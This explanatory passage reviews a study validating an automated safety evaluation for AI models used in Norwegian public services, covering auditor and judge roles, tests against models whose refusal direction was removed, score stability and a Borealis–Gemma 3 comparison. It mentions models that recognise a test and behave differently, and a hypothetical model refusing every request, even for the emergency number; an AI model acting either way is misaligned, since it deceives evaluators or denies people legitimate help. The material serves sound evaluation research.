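One check is whether the metric responds to a known difference. The researchers compared ordinary models with versions whose internal direction for producing refusals had been removed. Because this difference was planted, the evaluator knows that the altered version should score lower. They measured separation by AUROC, the chance that a random run of the ordinary model scores higher than a random run of the altered one. AUROC was between 0.89 and 1.00 at every model size, as long as the auditor and the judge were among the two larger models available for these roles.

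**Dependence on the model under test.** A score could vary mainly because of who asks the questions or who grades the answers. The researchers therefore analysed how much each of the three roles contributed, using a statistic called partial $\eta^2$:

$$\text{partial } \eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation due to this role}}{\text{variation due to this role} + \text{unexplained variation}}.$$

The model under test accounted for 0.52 of the variation, the auditor for 0.28 and the judge for 0.25. These shares add up to more than 1 because each is calculated with the other two roles left out of the denominator. If the three contributions simply add up, the model under test accounts for roughly 39% of all the variation, the auditor for 14% and the judge for 12%, and the rest is unexplained. The model under test is therefore the largest single influence, but most of the variation comes from something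 else. The pool included the altered models, which one would expect to increase the share from the model under test, but Gautam and colleagues report similar results for the ordinary and altered models separately.

**Stability.** For ordinary models, the score from a single run was on average 8.3 points away from the average of all ten, while the average of nine runs was only 0.9 points away. The researchers conclude that scores settle to within about one point after ten runs. This is too optimistic, because the nine runs are part of the ten. Leaving out one run always moves the average by exactly one ninth of that run's distance from the ten-run average, so the same drop from 8.3 to 0.9 would appear however noisy the scores were. A better measure of stability is how far a new set of ten runs would be from the long-run average, and the 8.3 points imply that this distance would typically be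 nearly 3 points. Differences of 15 or 20 points between models would still be clear, but a difference of 5 points might not be.

The choice of auditor and judge also matters in ways these three tests don't fully capture. When checked against a much stronger judge, the smallest judge gave a good or nearly good grade to 44% of the conversations with severe failures, while the two larger judges did so for about 10%. An auditor that is good at finding failures can also be bad at comparing models. The strongest auditor drove even ordinary models to such low scores that the differences between them almost disappeared.

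The researchers then used the tool to compare two families of models, Borealis and Gemma 3, on a larger set of 36 scenarios. At the largest size, Borealis scored 6 points higher and had fewer critical failures (15.3% against 22.8%). But on scenarios about language, the two were nearly equal on average, and Borealis had more critical failures at three of the four sizes. An agency that cared mainly about language could not have seen this from a single overall score.

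Gautam and colleagues state that passing the three tests doesn't prove that the score reflects safety in Norwegian public services. The tests show that the score responds to what a model does and not just to noise or to the choice of auditor and judge. People who know the agency's work have to judge whether the scenarios cover the harms that matter to it. The altered models differ from the ordinary ones mainly in how they refuse, so separating the two is little evidence that the score can detect other dangers, such as a model confidently giving someone the wrong rules for a benefit. The tool also has no safeguards against models that recognise a test and behave differently.

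A metric can pass all three tests and still measure safety badly. Suppose the safety score were just the share of replies that contain a refusal. It would separate ordinary models from versions that no longer refuse. It would depend heavily on the model under test and hardly at all on a judge, and it could be very stable over repeated runs. Yet it would give the highest score to a model that refused every request, even one for the emergency services number.

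The researchers suggest trying their tests on deliberately bad metrics. An agency could also add contrasts closer to its own risks. For example, it could give one copy of a model last year's benefit rules and another copy the current ones, then check that the first scores lower. If both copies get the same score, the metric is missing an error that could cost people money, even if it separates models that refuse from models that don't.
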